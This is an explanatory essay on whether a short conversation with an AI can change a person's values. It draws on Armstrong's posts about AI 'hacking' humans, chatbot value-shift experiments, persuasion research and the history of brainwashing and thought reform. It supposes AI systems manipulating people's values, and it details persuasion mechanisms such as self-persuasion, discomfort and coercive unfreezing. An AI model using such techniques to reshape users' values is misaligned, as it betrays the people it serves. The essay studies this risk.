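# Can a brief conversation with an AI change a person's values and goals?

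## Beliefs, attitudes, values and goals, and the question of a ten-minute conversation

Whether a short conversation with an AI system can change a person's values, rather than their opinion on a particular topic, is a question for both AI safety research and the psychology of persuasion. The scenario comes from Stuart Armstrong's *New circumstances, new values?* (2017), a post of a few paragraphs on the forum LessWrong by a researcher then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Almost nobody objects to a pleasant, low-key ten-minute talk between two people who disagree, but most people object to brainwashing, which Armstrong pictures as turning someone into an obedient follower who betrays every ideal they once held. Armstrong then asks what happens when the talk and the brainwashing are the same thing.

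The post makes three fairly modest factual claims: that no human can currently overwhelm most other humans in ten minutes of talking and rewrite their goals into anything else, that an AI "may well be capable of doing so", and that nobody knows how hard the feat is in any absolute sense. This is a high bar, because the speaker would have to change the goals of "most" people, and change them into "anything else", meaning whatever the speaker likes. A chatbot that moved some people slightly in one direction would fall far short of it.

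Armstrong's one piece of evidence is that people have fallen in love in under ten minutes. This suggests that something deep in a person can change quickly, but not that anyone can deliberately cause such a change in a chosen person. One commenter on *New circumstances, new values?* argued that falling in love works mostly below consciousness, through smell, movement and touch, so an AI limited to words would have no direct access to the process. Another granted that nobody knows whether falling in love that fast is mostly luck or something one could reliably provoke.

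Four months earlier, *Hacking humans* (Armstrong, 2017) had distinguished three meanings of an AI "hacking" a human. The AI may get the person to perform a specific action, by convincing, tricking or forcing them. It may change the person's values, so that they prefer different outcomes. Or it may overwhelm the person's independence completely and leave them a weak extension of itself. The question of the ten-minute conversation is about changed values, although the obedient follower in the scenario has lost their independence too. A person's values can change without this loss of independence, and they may pursue their new values stubbornly, even against whoever instilled them. A person can also do what someone else wants without any change in values, as when they hand their savings to a swindler.

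In the comments under *Hacking humans*, several readers asked why an AI should differ from a charismatic human. Armstrong answered that people distinguish methods of persuasion partly by how powerful they are, and that an AI might achieve through a quiet chat what otherwise takes sleep deprivation and endless repetition. A sceptic called Han replied that being a computer does not make an AI charismatic, and that such an AI would have to understand human social feelings better than humans do. In 2017 neither could point to an experiment. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) have since run one. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, they had 150 adults talk to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes and measured their value priorities before and after.

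### One person, one decision

To interpret such experiments, we need to distinguish several kinds of change. Rahman and colleagues open with an example that can illustrate all of them. Suppose a firm in another city offers Nadia a better-paid job, but her partner prefers the city where they live now.

A *belief* is something a person takes to be true. Nadia believes the new salary will leave her better off, until she looks up the rents and finds it won't. She may now turn the job down, but she cares about money, success and her partner as much as before.

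An *attitude* is how far a person favours or opposes a particular thing. An unfriendly meeting with her future boss could put Nadia off this job without changing her ambition or her views on the pay. In *Attitudes and Values*, Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) describe attitudes as likes and dislikes of anything one can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. They write that values are more abstract and matter more to a person's sense of who they are.

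A *moral judgment* is an assessment of how wrong or acceptable a particular act is. Nadia might at first think it wrong to accept the job before she has talked to her partner, and later think it acceptable. Her liking for the job and her devotion to her partner could stay the same.

A *goal* is a specific outcome a person intends to bring about, such as signing the contract by Friday. If the firm withdraws its offer, Nadia will drop that goal, but the same ambition may lead her to seek a promotion in her current job. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, traces the distinction between goals and values to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that people can reach a goal but never a value. Fairness, for example, guides what someone does, but they never finish achieving it. Armstrong uses "goals" more loosely, to include values as well.

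A *value* is a broad aim, such as security or achievement, that guides a person's choices across situations. If achievement itself came to matter less to Nadia, we would expect this to affect her answers to this offer and the next, as well as how she spends her weekends. Psychologists often describe values as beliefs about what is desirable, but here "belief" refers only to beliefs about facts.

*Value priorities* are the relative importance a person gives to different values, as reported at a given moment. Nadia may put achievement ahead of her partner's happiness after lunch with an ambitious friend, then reverse the order by the weekend. Rahman and colleagues write that a person's underlying hierarchy of values usually shifts over years, while the priorities active during a single judgment respond to context and best predict the choice made then. A conversation at the right moment could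 therefore change Nadia's decision without having a lasting effect on her values.

One commenter on Armstrong's post objected to it by, in effect, distinguishing beliefs from values. The commenter argued that people have always wanted to keep control of their own minds, and that if they came to fear conversations with AI, only their expectation of what a conversation does would have changed. This seems right about people's opinion of conversation, but it leaves open whether the conversation could change the values of the person having it.

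### Schwartz's circle and the portrait questionnaire

Much of the research on value change rests on the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) derives ten basic values from people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and what groups need to survive. He arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, seeking success and seeking power tend to help each other, while someone bent on their own success is likely to neglect people who need their help. Schwartz (2022) notes that people do pursue opposing values, but through different acts at different times.

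The circle is a continuum, and Schwartz (2021) says in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that researchers may divide it into as many or as few parts as they find useful. A refined version has nineteen values, and the coarsest common division has four higher-order groups.

| Higher-order group | Basic values in it | What they emphasise | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
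| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought, novelty | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Own success, control over people and resources | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restraint, continuity | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Welfare of close others, of all people and of nature | Social |

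Hedonism, the tenth value, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. The last column separates values that regulate how people express their own interests from values that regulate how they relate to others. The division isn't sharp, because security and universalism mainly concern other people but also bear on one's own interests. Nadia's ambition falls on the personal side and her care for her partner on the social side.

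Hanel and colleagues report that researchers have found the same circular structure in over 80 countries. They also cite experiments in which making one kind of value more important to participants made neighbouring values more important and opposing values less important, but did not affect values at right angles to it on the circle. A real shift in priorities after talking to a chatbot should therefore change the ratings of several related values, whereas a participant who merely repeats a word the chatbot often used might rate only one item higher.

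Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure values. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and mark one of six boxes, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", to show how much each person resembles them. The portraits never identify values as the subject. The 2021 revision guide lists a version with 57 portraits, three for each of the nineteen refined values. Nearly everyone finishes it in four to eight minutes.

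Raw ratings don't directly show a person's priorities, because some people give higher ratings than others across all values. Suppose Nadia's average ratings are 6 for achievement, 5 for benevolence, 5 for security and 4 for hedonism, and a colleague's are 4, 3, 3 and 2. Nadia's mean is 5 and the colleague's is 3. Subtracting each person's mean from their ratings gives both of them +1, 0, 0 and −1, so they rank the four values the same way even though Nadia's ratings are higher. Schwartz considers this kind of correction critical because he thinks trade-offs between values are what influence behaviour.

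Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the correction removes some real information, because someone who gives low marks to every value may care less about values as guides to life. This matters for Armstrong's question. If a conversation turned Nadia's ratings into her colleague's, so that everything she once cared about mattered two points less to her, the corrected scores would show no change. Corrected scores also always sum to roughly zero, as Rahman and colleagues point out, so a rise in one value lowers the scores of the others even if their ratings stay the same. Rahman and colleagues' main measure, the average for personal values minus the average for social values, is less affected by the correction because the person's mean cancels out in the subtraction, but it would also miss a uniform drop in how much her values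 matter to her.

### Reading the size of a shift

Researchers usually report such shifts as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores ordinarily spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these labels are arbitrary and that small effects can have large consequences, as when a programme with a *d* of 0.1 reliably reduces suicides. Effects in social psychology are generally smaller than the conventional values, and *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (2026) cites 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 as small, medium and large for that field.

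If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the people who had the conversation scored above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect. The rewriting that Armstrong imagined would require a *d* several times the value conventionally called "large". Because *d* is based on averages, a value of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved by half a standard deviation, or that a quarter of them moved by two and the rest stayed where they were, which are very different results for someone worried about brainwashing.

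To know that the conversation caused the shift, researchers need a randomly assigned control group that goes through the same procedure without the part being tested. How to interpret a difference between the groups depends on what the control group does instead. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the controls read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma, so the comparison isolates the effect of the live exchange from any effect of merely reading AI-written considerations.

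Control groups also guard against regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme first ratings to be less extreme when repeated, by chance alone. Francis Galton noticed over a century ago that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes how easily people can mistake the effect for a programme's success when there is no equivalent comparison group. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, suspected that it partly explains why people in the control groups of brief alcohol-counselling trials also tend to drink less. Among 967 people in New Zealand who reported on their drinking twice, six months apart, those with higher first scores tended to show larger falls. If a chatbot study selected people with extreme moral views and had no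 control group, researchers could mistake the same drift for persuasion.

### What would count as a change of values

A study can pass all these checks and still show a change in something other than values. Four more requirements follow from what a value is.

Evidence that a conversation changed someone's values has to come from a measure of values. Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer value priorities from attitudes to specific issues, because several values can underlie one attitude. Someone who picks free speech as the nation's most important goal may be tolerant, or may be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Answers to attitude questions also change with the news. In one widely used four-question survey, replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many respondents counted as materialists. If a chatbot persuades Nadia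 to support a new tax, the change may not involve her values.

The shift also has to carry over to new cases, since values by definition apply across situations. If Nadia gives achievement more weight after the conversation, but only when she thinks about this one job, then only her attitude to the job has changed. Rahman and colleagues at least partly tested for this by giving participants a different dilemma at each stage and using a questionnaire whose portraits mentioned none of the dilemmas.

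A shift in priorities has to persist to count as a change of values. Steinert notes that priming, in which researchers activate an idea without a person's awareness, can make a value seem more important for a while but probably produces no lasting change. There is no agreed length of time that a shift must last, so the timing of the last measurement matters. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, that measurement came one task after the conversation, in sessions with a median length of under half an hour. Such a design can test whether an effect lasts more than a few minutes, but not whether it lasts a month.

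Finally, the change has to affect conduct. Schwartz concedes that people's reports of their own values might be largely lip service, but cites studies linking these reports to voting, choice of university subject and cooperation, among other things. But as of 2021, Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had followed the whole chain from values through attitudes to actual rather than self-reported behaviour. A change in conduct also does not by itself show that a person's values have changed. If Nadia turns the job down after talking to a chatbot, she may have come to care less about success, or she may simply have learned about the rents from the chatbot.

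## How stable values are, and what short interventions by people have done

To judge how much a chatbot changes someone's values, we need to know how much values change when nobody is trying to change them, and how much people have managed to change them without AI.

### Values over the years

The best evidence on how stable values are comes from panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly. For *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, seven times between 2008 and 2020. They checked whether people kept their places relative to one another, for example whether someone who cared more about security than most people in one survey still did in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place, and 0 would mean that earlier answers did not predict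 later ones. The average across nine values was 0.53 from one survey to the next and 0.44 over the twelve years. The researchers also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, though it was below 0.47 for a quarter of the sample.

These figures probably understate how stable values are. The correlation had already dropped to 0.53 after one year, and it was about the same for surveys three years apart. Steady drift would have kept lowering it, so much of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is probably noise, such as hasty answers, moods, or an item that someone read differently the second time. If we assume that real values hardly change within a year, we can divide 0.44 by 0.53 to get a rough estimate of about 0.83 for how stable the values themselves were over twelve years.

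The noise matters for anyone reading a chatbot study. If two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, then

$$\text{standard deviation of the changes} = \sqrt{2(1-r)} \times \text{standard deviation of the scores}$$

With *r* = 0.53, this comes to 0.97. Between two surveys, with nobody trying to influence them, about a third of people would move up or down on a given value by roughly one standard deviation or more. Answers given half an hour apart presumably agree more closely. Still, a conversation that moved everyone by a *d* of 0.4 would show up in the average of a large group but be nearly impossible to detect in one person's answers.

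Other panel studies found similar results. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, fewer than 200 Germans, aged about 28 at the start, had their values measured at intervals of three and a half years. The correlations between measurements mostly lay between 0.54 and 0.69. These were for higher-order groups of values, which reduce some of the noise by combining several values. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) followed 2,875 Australian adults over two years and found that the values people rated as more important also tended to be more stable. Personality traits did not follow this pattern. If it holds generally, the values that matter most to a person are also the hardest to change, including in a short conversation. However, long studies of this kind are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value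 development of Dutch adults* reports only two earlier ones that covered the whole adult lifespan.

Most of the change in the Dutch panel was among the young. The average correlation between a person's first and last ranking was 0.48 for Millennials and 0.64 for Baby Boomers. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, write that values also tend to change when people go to university, become parents, migrate or experience war, and suggest that people come to favour whichever values help them cope with the new situation. Migration shows that adults' values can change, but it is a poor model for a short conversation because a migrant has to adjust to a new culture every day for years.

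### From self-confrontation to half an hour of benevolence

Deliberate attempts to change values quickly go back to Milton Rokeach, a psychologist who ran a series of such studies at Michigan State University from the late 1960s. In his method, called self-confrontation, students first rank a list of values. They then read an argument that connects equality with support for civil rights and implies that people who rank freedom far above equality care more about their own freedom than about other people's. Students who think of themselves as fair-minded but ranked equality near the bottom now have a reason to be dissatisfied with their ranking.

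Rokeach believed that the procedure would produce change whatever values were involved. In a thesis at the same university, Brown tested this by altering the argument. When he removed civil rights and replaced freedom with happiness, the students did not differ from a control group. When he replaced only freedom and kept civil rights, the students' ranking of equality rose over six weeks, but their attitude to civil rights did not become more favourable. Brown concluded that the students had changed because the mention of civil rights made them feel selfish. If so, self-confrontation works only where an argument can shame people in the desired direction, and it could not turn their goals into just "anything else".

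A later British experiment counts somewhat against Brown. As Russo and colleagues describe it, 175 undergraduates ranked their values and then saw an invented average ranking by their peers. Depending on the group, the target values at the top of this ranking were self-enhancement, self-transcendence, openness to change or conservation. The students compared the ranking with their own, read a short essay in favour of the target values, and wrote down why their peers might value them so highly. Overall, the target values rose and the opposite ones fell. The researchers could thus choose which values rose, but they measured the change straight away.

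Russo and colleagues found 25 such experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, that tried to change values as Schwartz defines them. The reported effect sizes were mostly small to medium. In the examples below, the size of the effect depends little on the effort involved, except when people were confined for six months.

| What participants did | Participants | What changed | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
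| Looked at ten pictures evoking Western or Chinese culture | 179 students familiar with both cultures | Personal values rose after Western pictures, social values after Chinese ones | 0.40 and 0.43 |
| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | 154 German pupils aged 13 to 15 | Universalism rose, conservation fell | 0.40 and 0.53 |
| Did 30 minutes of exercises about helping others | 36 Israeli students | Self-transcendence rose | 0.53 |
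| Lived in a sealed space simulator for 180 days | 4 Chinese adults, no control group | Benevolence rose, universalism fell | 2.08 and 1.82 |

In the study in the first row, ten pictures shifted students between personal and social values about as much as the chatbots did in the study by Rahman and colleagues. Both effects faded quickly.

The intervention that other researchers cite most often as evidence of lasting change took half an hour. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), students read evidence that caring for others is good for you and more common than most people think. They then ticked off helpful things they had done, wrote about one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important. A control group did parallel exercises about personality. In a second experiment, with 46 students, the intervention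 also made helpful behaviour more likely (*d* = 0.64). In a third, with 58 students, the researchers found an effect on values four weeks later (*d* = 0.43).

The figures 0.53 and 0.43 come from different students, so the difference between them doesn't show that the effect declined over four weeks. The groups were also small, with 18 people in each for the first figure and 29 in each for the second. Russo and colleagues put the statistical power of these tests at 0.69 and 0.73, so about three in ten such experiments would miss the effects even if they were as large as reported. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only large estimates reach statistical significance in a small sample. Russo and colleagues also suspect that researchers leave failed experiments unpublished, which would make the published evidence look stronger than it is.

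The results may also reflect experimenter demand, where participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A student who has just spent half an hour writing about the importance of kindness can easily tell which answers are wanted, and may give them out of politeness. The control group cannot rule this out, because its members didn't get the same hint. In 20 of the 25 experiments, the researchers wanted to raise self-transcendence in at least some participants, and these are the values that people most like to be seen to have. Demand is a harder way to explain an effect measured four weeks later or an effect on behavior, so the second and third experiments by Arieli and colleagues are stronger evidence than the first, even though they are small.

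Only one other experiment in the review had a long follow-up. In it, Hirose, a Japanese researcher, asked participants to imagine how pleasant it would be to realise each of their values. The ratings rose immediately, but three months later the increase remained only for protection of the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues add that Japanese politicians were talking a great deal about justice and order at the time, which may have sustained the increase for those two values.

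### Defending answers one never gave

Participants in these experiments knew which values they were reading and writing about, but researchers at Lund University in Sweden got people to argue against their own views without noticing. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people walking through a park rated their agreement with twelve moral statements on a clipboard. About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity, and the others rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email. When they turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should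 be permitted.

Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals as their own view, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The researchers call this choice blindness. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals, and people corrected reversed principles no more often than reversed issues. Politeness probably doesn't explain the results, because participants could hardly guess what the study was about and could easily have said they had ticked the wrong box, as many did. Hall and colleagues also gave everyone several chances afterwards to say that something had felt wrong.

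In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether the new opinion lasts. They repeated the trick on a tablet with 140 people, moving two of each person's political answers across the midpoint of a 100-point scale. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same statements again a few minutes later, the altered answers had moved about 13 points further towards the false position than the unaltered ones. After a week, the difference was between 4 and 5 points.

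The shifts were larger for the manipulations that people accepted. Right afterwards, 73% of those answers were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original, and 41% still were a week later, compared with around 12% of untouched answers. But people were less confident about these opinions to begin with, so they are not representative of people's convictions. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

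Results from other countries are more mixed. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although earlier research in Sweden had found one. Participants were less confident in the manipulated answers, even when they had not noticed the manipulation. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the changes when the researchers used a paper trick, but 41% in a second experiment with a different design. One explanation is that people know computers malfunction, but a paper form that rewrites itself seems impossible, so they conclude that they must have meant what is written there.

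All of this evidence concerns attitudes and moral judgments. The principle about welfare and integrity comes close to a trade-off between two values, but Hall and colleagues did not test whether people who defended the side they had not chosen later weighed those values differently in other cases.

### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The closest human equivalent to Armstrong's pleasant ten-minute talk is deep canvassing, in which volunteers have unhurried, personal conversations with voters at their doors. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports on 56 canvassers in Miami who spoke to voters for about ten minutes each about the rights of transgender people. The canvasser asked for the voter's opinion, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked the voter to recall a time when others had judged them negatively for being different. The canvasser then encouraged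 the voter to see a similarity between that experience and what transgender people go through. At the end, the voter said whether the exercise had changed their mind.

The researchers randomly assigned households to this conversation or to one about recycling, and compared the 501 people who came to the door. The conversation raised voters' warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a larger change than the average American's warming towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The treated group was still more accepting three months later. Once the survey explained the word "transgender", these voters also supported a law against discrimination more than the comparison group did, and still did after watching a hostile campaign advertisement. The researchers presented the surveys as a general university opinion poll and mixed the relevant questions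 in with dozens of others, to keep people from giving the answers they thought the canvassers wanted.

The result needed replication more than most, because *Science* had recently retracted another paper about canvassing by the same Los Angeles organisation. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, ran three further experiments with 6,869 voters. Conversations in which canvassers listened without judgment and exchanged personal stories with voters reduced hostility to unauthorised immigrants for at least four months. Otherwise identical conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect. This also makes it less likely that voters were just giving the answers they thought were wanted, since both groups could tell what the canvassers wanted. But the effects were very small, with a *d* of 0.08 in two of the experiments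 and 0.04 in the third. At 0.08, about 53% of the people who had the conversation would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

Deep canvassing changes attitudes toward a group and toward policies about it, but it may well leave values unchanged. A voter who remembers being judged unfairly already thinks such treatment is wrong, and the canvasser only has to get them to apply that belief to people they had not considered.

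Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, concluded that social conformity lasts no more than three days. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 photographed women, and after each rating they saw what was supposedly the average rating from 200 other students. When they rated the faces again, the group's influence was still there after three days but not after seven. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, cite this result when they suggest that influence by AI, which lasted two weeks in their own experiment, may be more enduring than influence by humans. The comparison is weak because the students only saw a number next to a face. They had no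 conversation, heard no reasons and had little cause to think about the matter again. The effects of deep canvassing, in which people do talk to each other, have lasted for months.

### Three ways a conversation could work

The simplest mechanism is to make a value salient, as Nadia's lunch with her ambitious friend did. Talk of promotion brings achievement to mind because she associates the two, so she would rate the portraits of ambitious people higher after lunch than she would have that morning. Russo and colleagues distinguish between making a value more accessible and making it more important, but a questionnaire filled in right after the conversation cannot separate the two effects.

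Self-confrontation works through discomfort instead. Nadia thinks of herself as a devoted partner, and the friend remarks that she has put her work first in every big decision for years. She could relieve the discomfort by giving achievement less weight from now on, but she could also dispute the facts or decide that the friend is self-righteous. Kalla and Broockman argue that people often resist persuasion because giving in would mean admitting a mistake or feeling manipulated. On this view, a persuader who points out an inconsistency risks provoking this resistance, and the canvassers were right to avoid judging anyone.

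Third, people may persuade themselves. If the friend asks Nadia why her relationship matters to her, she will search her memory and find reasons. They fit her life better than any the friend could have offered, and she has no motive to argue with them. Having heard herself make the case, she may conclude that she believes it. The experiment by Strandberg and colleagues isolates this step fairly well. Half of the participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while the others had to explain them. Among those who accepted an altered answer, explaining it added almost 10 points to the shift. The essay in the benevolence intervention probably worked in a similar way, but the exercises combined all three mechanisms, so we can't tell which one caused the effect.

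Self-persuasion also raises a doubt about the reassuring figures from the panel studies. Some psychologists think values are truisms, which people absorb while growing up and rarely hear disputed, so they never develop arguments to defend them. Opinions on contested policies, by contrast, have already faced many arguments. In experiments that Russo and colleagues review, students who read an attack on the value of equality became less favourable to it and less sure of their view, whereas practice in arguing about equality helped students hold on to the value. If this is right, values may be stable over twelve years mainly because ordinary life rarely challenges them. A correlation of 0.44 or 0.83 would then be a poor guide to how well values would hold up against a skilled and patient opponent.

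### Reported priorities or the hierarchy underneath

Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers can change how important people say a value is to them, but describe the question of lasting change as "unsolved". The theory they draw on most, by the psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin, explains why lasting change should be hard. For a change to outlast the cue that prompted it, the person has to build the new priority into how they interpret later events, and this usually takes repetition.

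The limited evidence fits this theory. The effects of deep canvassing lasted for months and showed up in seemingly unrelated surveys, but they were effects on attitudes rather than values. The benevolence intervention comes closest to showing a lasting change in values. Its effect lasted four weeks in one small group, and another group behaved more helpfully. The very large shifts in the table come from four people who spent half a year in a sealed capsule, where they faced the new situation every day. People in coercive settings have even less chance to get away from whoever is trying to change them, whereas someone who talks to a friend or a canvasser for ten minutes goes back to the same partner, job and neighbours.

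## What the history of brainwashing shows

Armstrong's idea of an obedient follower who betrays every former ideal dates from the Cold War. In 1950 the American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" as a translation of *hsi nao*, "wash brain", a phrase that Chinese informants used for political re-education under the new Communist government. Hunter also worked in propaganda and intelligence, and historians have criticised the accuracy of his reports. But the word soon seemed to fit events in the Korean War, where American prisoners made propaganda broadcasts for their Chinese captors and some confessed to waging germ warfare.

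When the fighting ended in 1953, the US Army sent psychiatrists and psychologists to examine the returning prisoners. According to Hamilton (2023), they carried out nearly 4,000 assessments. One psychologist, Edgar Schein, concluded that the captors had been good at controlling the prisoners but bad at converting them. Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007) describes how the captors usually asked a prisoner to admit that America had some faults, then to write them down and sign the list, and finally to share it with a discussion group or over the radio. Few men avoided collaborating altogether, and most collaborated in ways that seemed trivial to them.

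Far fewer changed sides. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) reports that 21 Americans refused to go home, which is about half a percent of the number of assessments. Some of them may have stayed because they feared punishment. In Armstrong's terms, the captors got almost everyone to perform specific actions but changed the values of very few.

### Inside the cells

Another group of prisoners looked more like converts. They were Western students, doctors, businessmen and missionaries whom the Chinese authorities had held on the mainland, many for three to five years. On their release, some told reporters that they had been spies, had deserved their punishment and had been treated leniently. There was no evidence that they had spied, and their treatment had been brutal. Schein and colleagues write that only a few American civilians were brainwashed, if the word means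 genuine, extensive and lasting change in someone who resists it. They prefer "coercive persuasion", because the captors forced people to stay and be persuaded.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through the same programme, which its organisers called thought reform. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes a combination of confession, in which people renounce their past, and re-education, in which they learn to see the world as the Party does. Lifton rejects the popular image of brainwashing as an irresistible method of controlling minds.

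Lifton also proposed eight criteria for recognising such an environment. *Milieu control* is control over what people read, hear and say. Janja Lalich's *Thought-Reform System* (2024) adds that it extends to what people say to themselves, so that they spend no time on doubts. In *mystical manipulation*, leaders stage events that look spontaneous and seem to confirm their higher purpose. The *demand for purity* divides the world into good and evil and sets a standard that nobody can meet, which keeps everyone feeling guilty. The *cult of confession* lets people relieve this guilt, but only by exposing themselves to the group. *Sacred science* puts the doctrine beyond question, and *loading the language* replaces complicated thoughts with slogans. Under *doctrine over person*, people whose experience contradicts the doctrine must conclude that they have misunderstood their experience. The *dispensing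 of existence* lets the group decide who has a right to exist, and it may deny that right to outsiders.

Lifton's criteria describe an environment, and Schein's model covers what happens to a person in it. The model, which Schein took from Kurt Lewin, divides the process into unfreezing, changing and refreezing.

*Unfreezing* gives the person a motive to change. Schein thinks of a belief as held in place by opposing forces. For example, someone may believe that people have to put themselves first to survive. Their father thought so and selfishness has served them well, but they also want to be liked and feel guilty about those they have hurt. Small shifts in these forces change nothing, because people explain them away. The prisons produced shifts too large for that. Guards woke prisoners for interrogation and kept some in chains, and the authorities withheld mail or passed on only the bad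 news. Prisoners needed permission for the most trivial acts. Their cellmates had already confessed but could not advance until the newcomer did too. They accused the newcomer day and night, and counted even taking up too much room while asleep as selfishness.

Schein and colleagues think the physical hardship mattered less than the loss of everyone who could confirm the prisoners' idea of themselves. Judging by former prisoners' accounts, the group cell was a greater strain than solitary confinement, which was the common explanation for why prisoners weakened.

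*Changing* gives the person a direction. Prisoners who were ready to confess often did not know what to confess, and their cellmates rejected obvious inventions. Many began to identify with a cellmate who had a similar background, and to judge their own past by that person's standards. By those standards, attending a party at a Western embassy was contact with spies, and looking something up in a library for an embassy official was espionage. The prisoners had done such things, so they could now confess sincerely. The judges helped by making one accusation after another until they found some the prisoner had trouble refuting.

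*Refreezing* makes the change last. The new outlook has to fit the rest of the person's personality, and the people who matter to them have to support it. In prison, the accusations stopped, the cellmates became friendly, and daily study groups supplied reasons for the new views. After release, whether the change lasted depended on whom the prisoner went home to.

### What the prisoners kept

Almost everyone released from the mainland had made some kind of confession, but most had not changed their convictions. Some had confessed only to things they had really done and came home with their self-respect intact. Others had signed confessions they knew to be false, and their shame often turned into hatred of Communism. Some of them went on lecture tours to speak against it.

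Schein and colleagues found that a few of the apparent converts repeated Communist phrases over and over when they arrived. Within a few weeks to a year, these people had checked what they had learned against other information and decided that they had been coerced. Another very small group still held their new views when the researchers interviewed them three to five years after release. They distrusted ambition, success and money, cared more about the underprivileged, and agonised over small luxuries such as a few prints. Self-enhancement had fallen and self-transcendence, which lies opposite it on Schwartz's circle, had risen. Nobody gave them a values questionnaire, but we would expect this pattern from a real change of values.

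The captors still had not produced the change they wanted, because none of these people had transferred their basic loyalty to the Communists. They also seemed less willing than before to submit to absolute authority. They had adopted the broad ethical ideas that Communism shares with other creeds, including the missionaries' Christianity. So years of pressure could change some people's values, but the captors could not freely choose the new ones.

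The researchers also noticed that prisoners aged about 25 to 35 changed more than older ones, as did those who had not yet committed to a cause or group. Prisoners who spoke Chinese well were more vulnerable because so much of the pressure consisted of talk, and some "forgot" the language to protect themselves. Seeing a single act of brutality before the arrest could make someone almost immune. One medical missionary stopped taking the Communists seriously when soldiers mistook staplers for telegraph keys, and nothing in prison changed that opinion.

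These findings rest on interviews with only fifteen people, whom the researchers chose because they had either changed or resisted, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. The researchers call their conclusions hypotheses. We also can't learn much from this evidence about people who stayed in China, where their surroundings continued to support the new views. Lifton's Chinese subjects had fled the country, so his sample leaves out anyone who was content to remain. Schein and colleagues believed that thought reform had worked on parts of the Chinese population, but the Americans had the impression that most of their Chinese cellmates were learning to act reformed without committing to it. Someone who was acting would presumably also give the approved answers on a questionnaire.

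### A weekend with the Unification Church

In the 1970s, people began applying the word "brainwashing" to new religious movements as well as prisons. The best known of these movements was the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose young followers the press called Moonies. Many parents could not believe that their children had joined by choice, and some hired "deprogrammers" to get them out. Lifton later learned that deprogrammers were using his eight criteria, and that cult leaders were studying them too, apparently to show that their own groups did not meet them.

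Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the church for nearly seven years. British Religion in Numbers lists her survey data from 1978 and 1979, which cover 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. The workshops were intense, and the hosts never left a guest alone. They also flattered their guests, and Barker reported that someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose.

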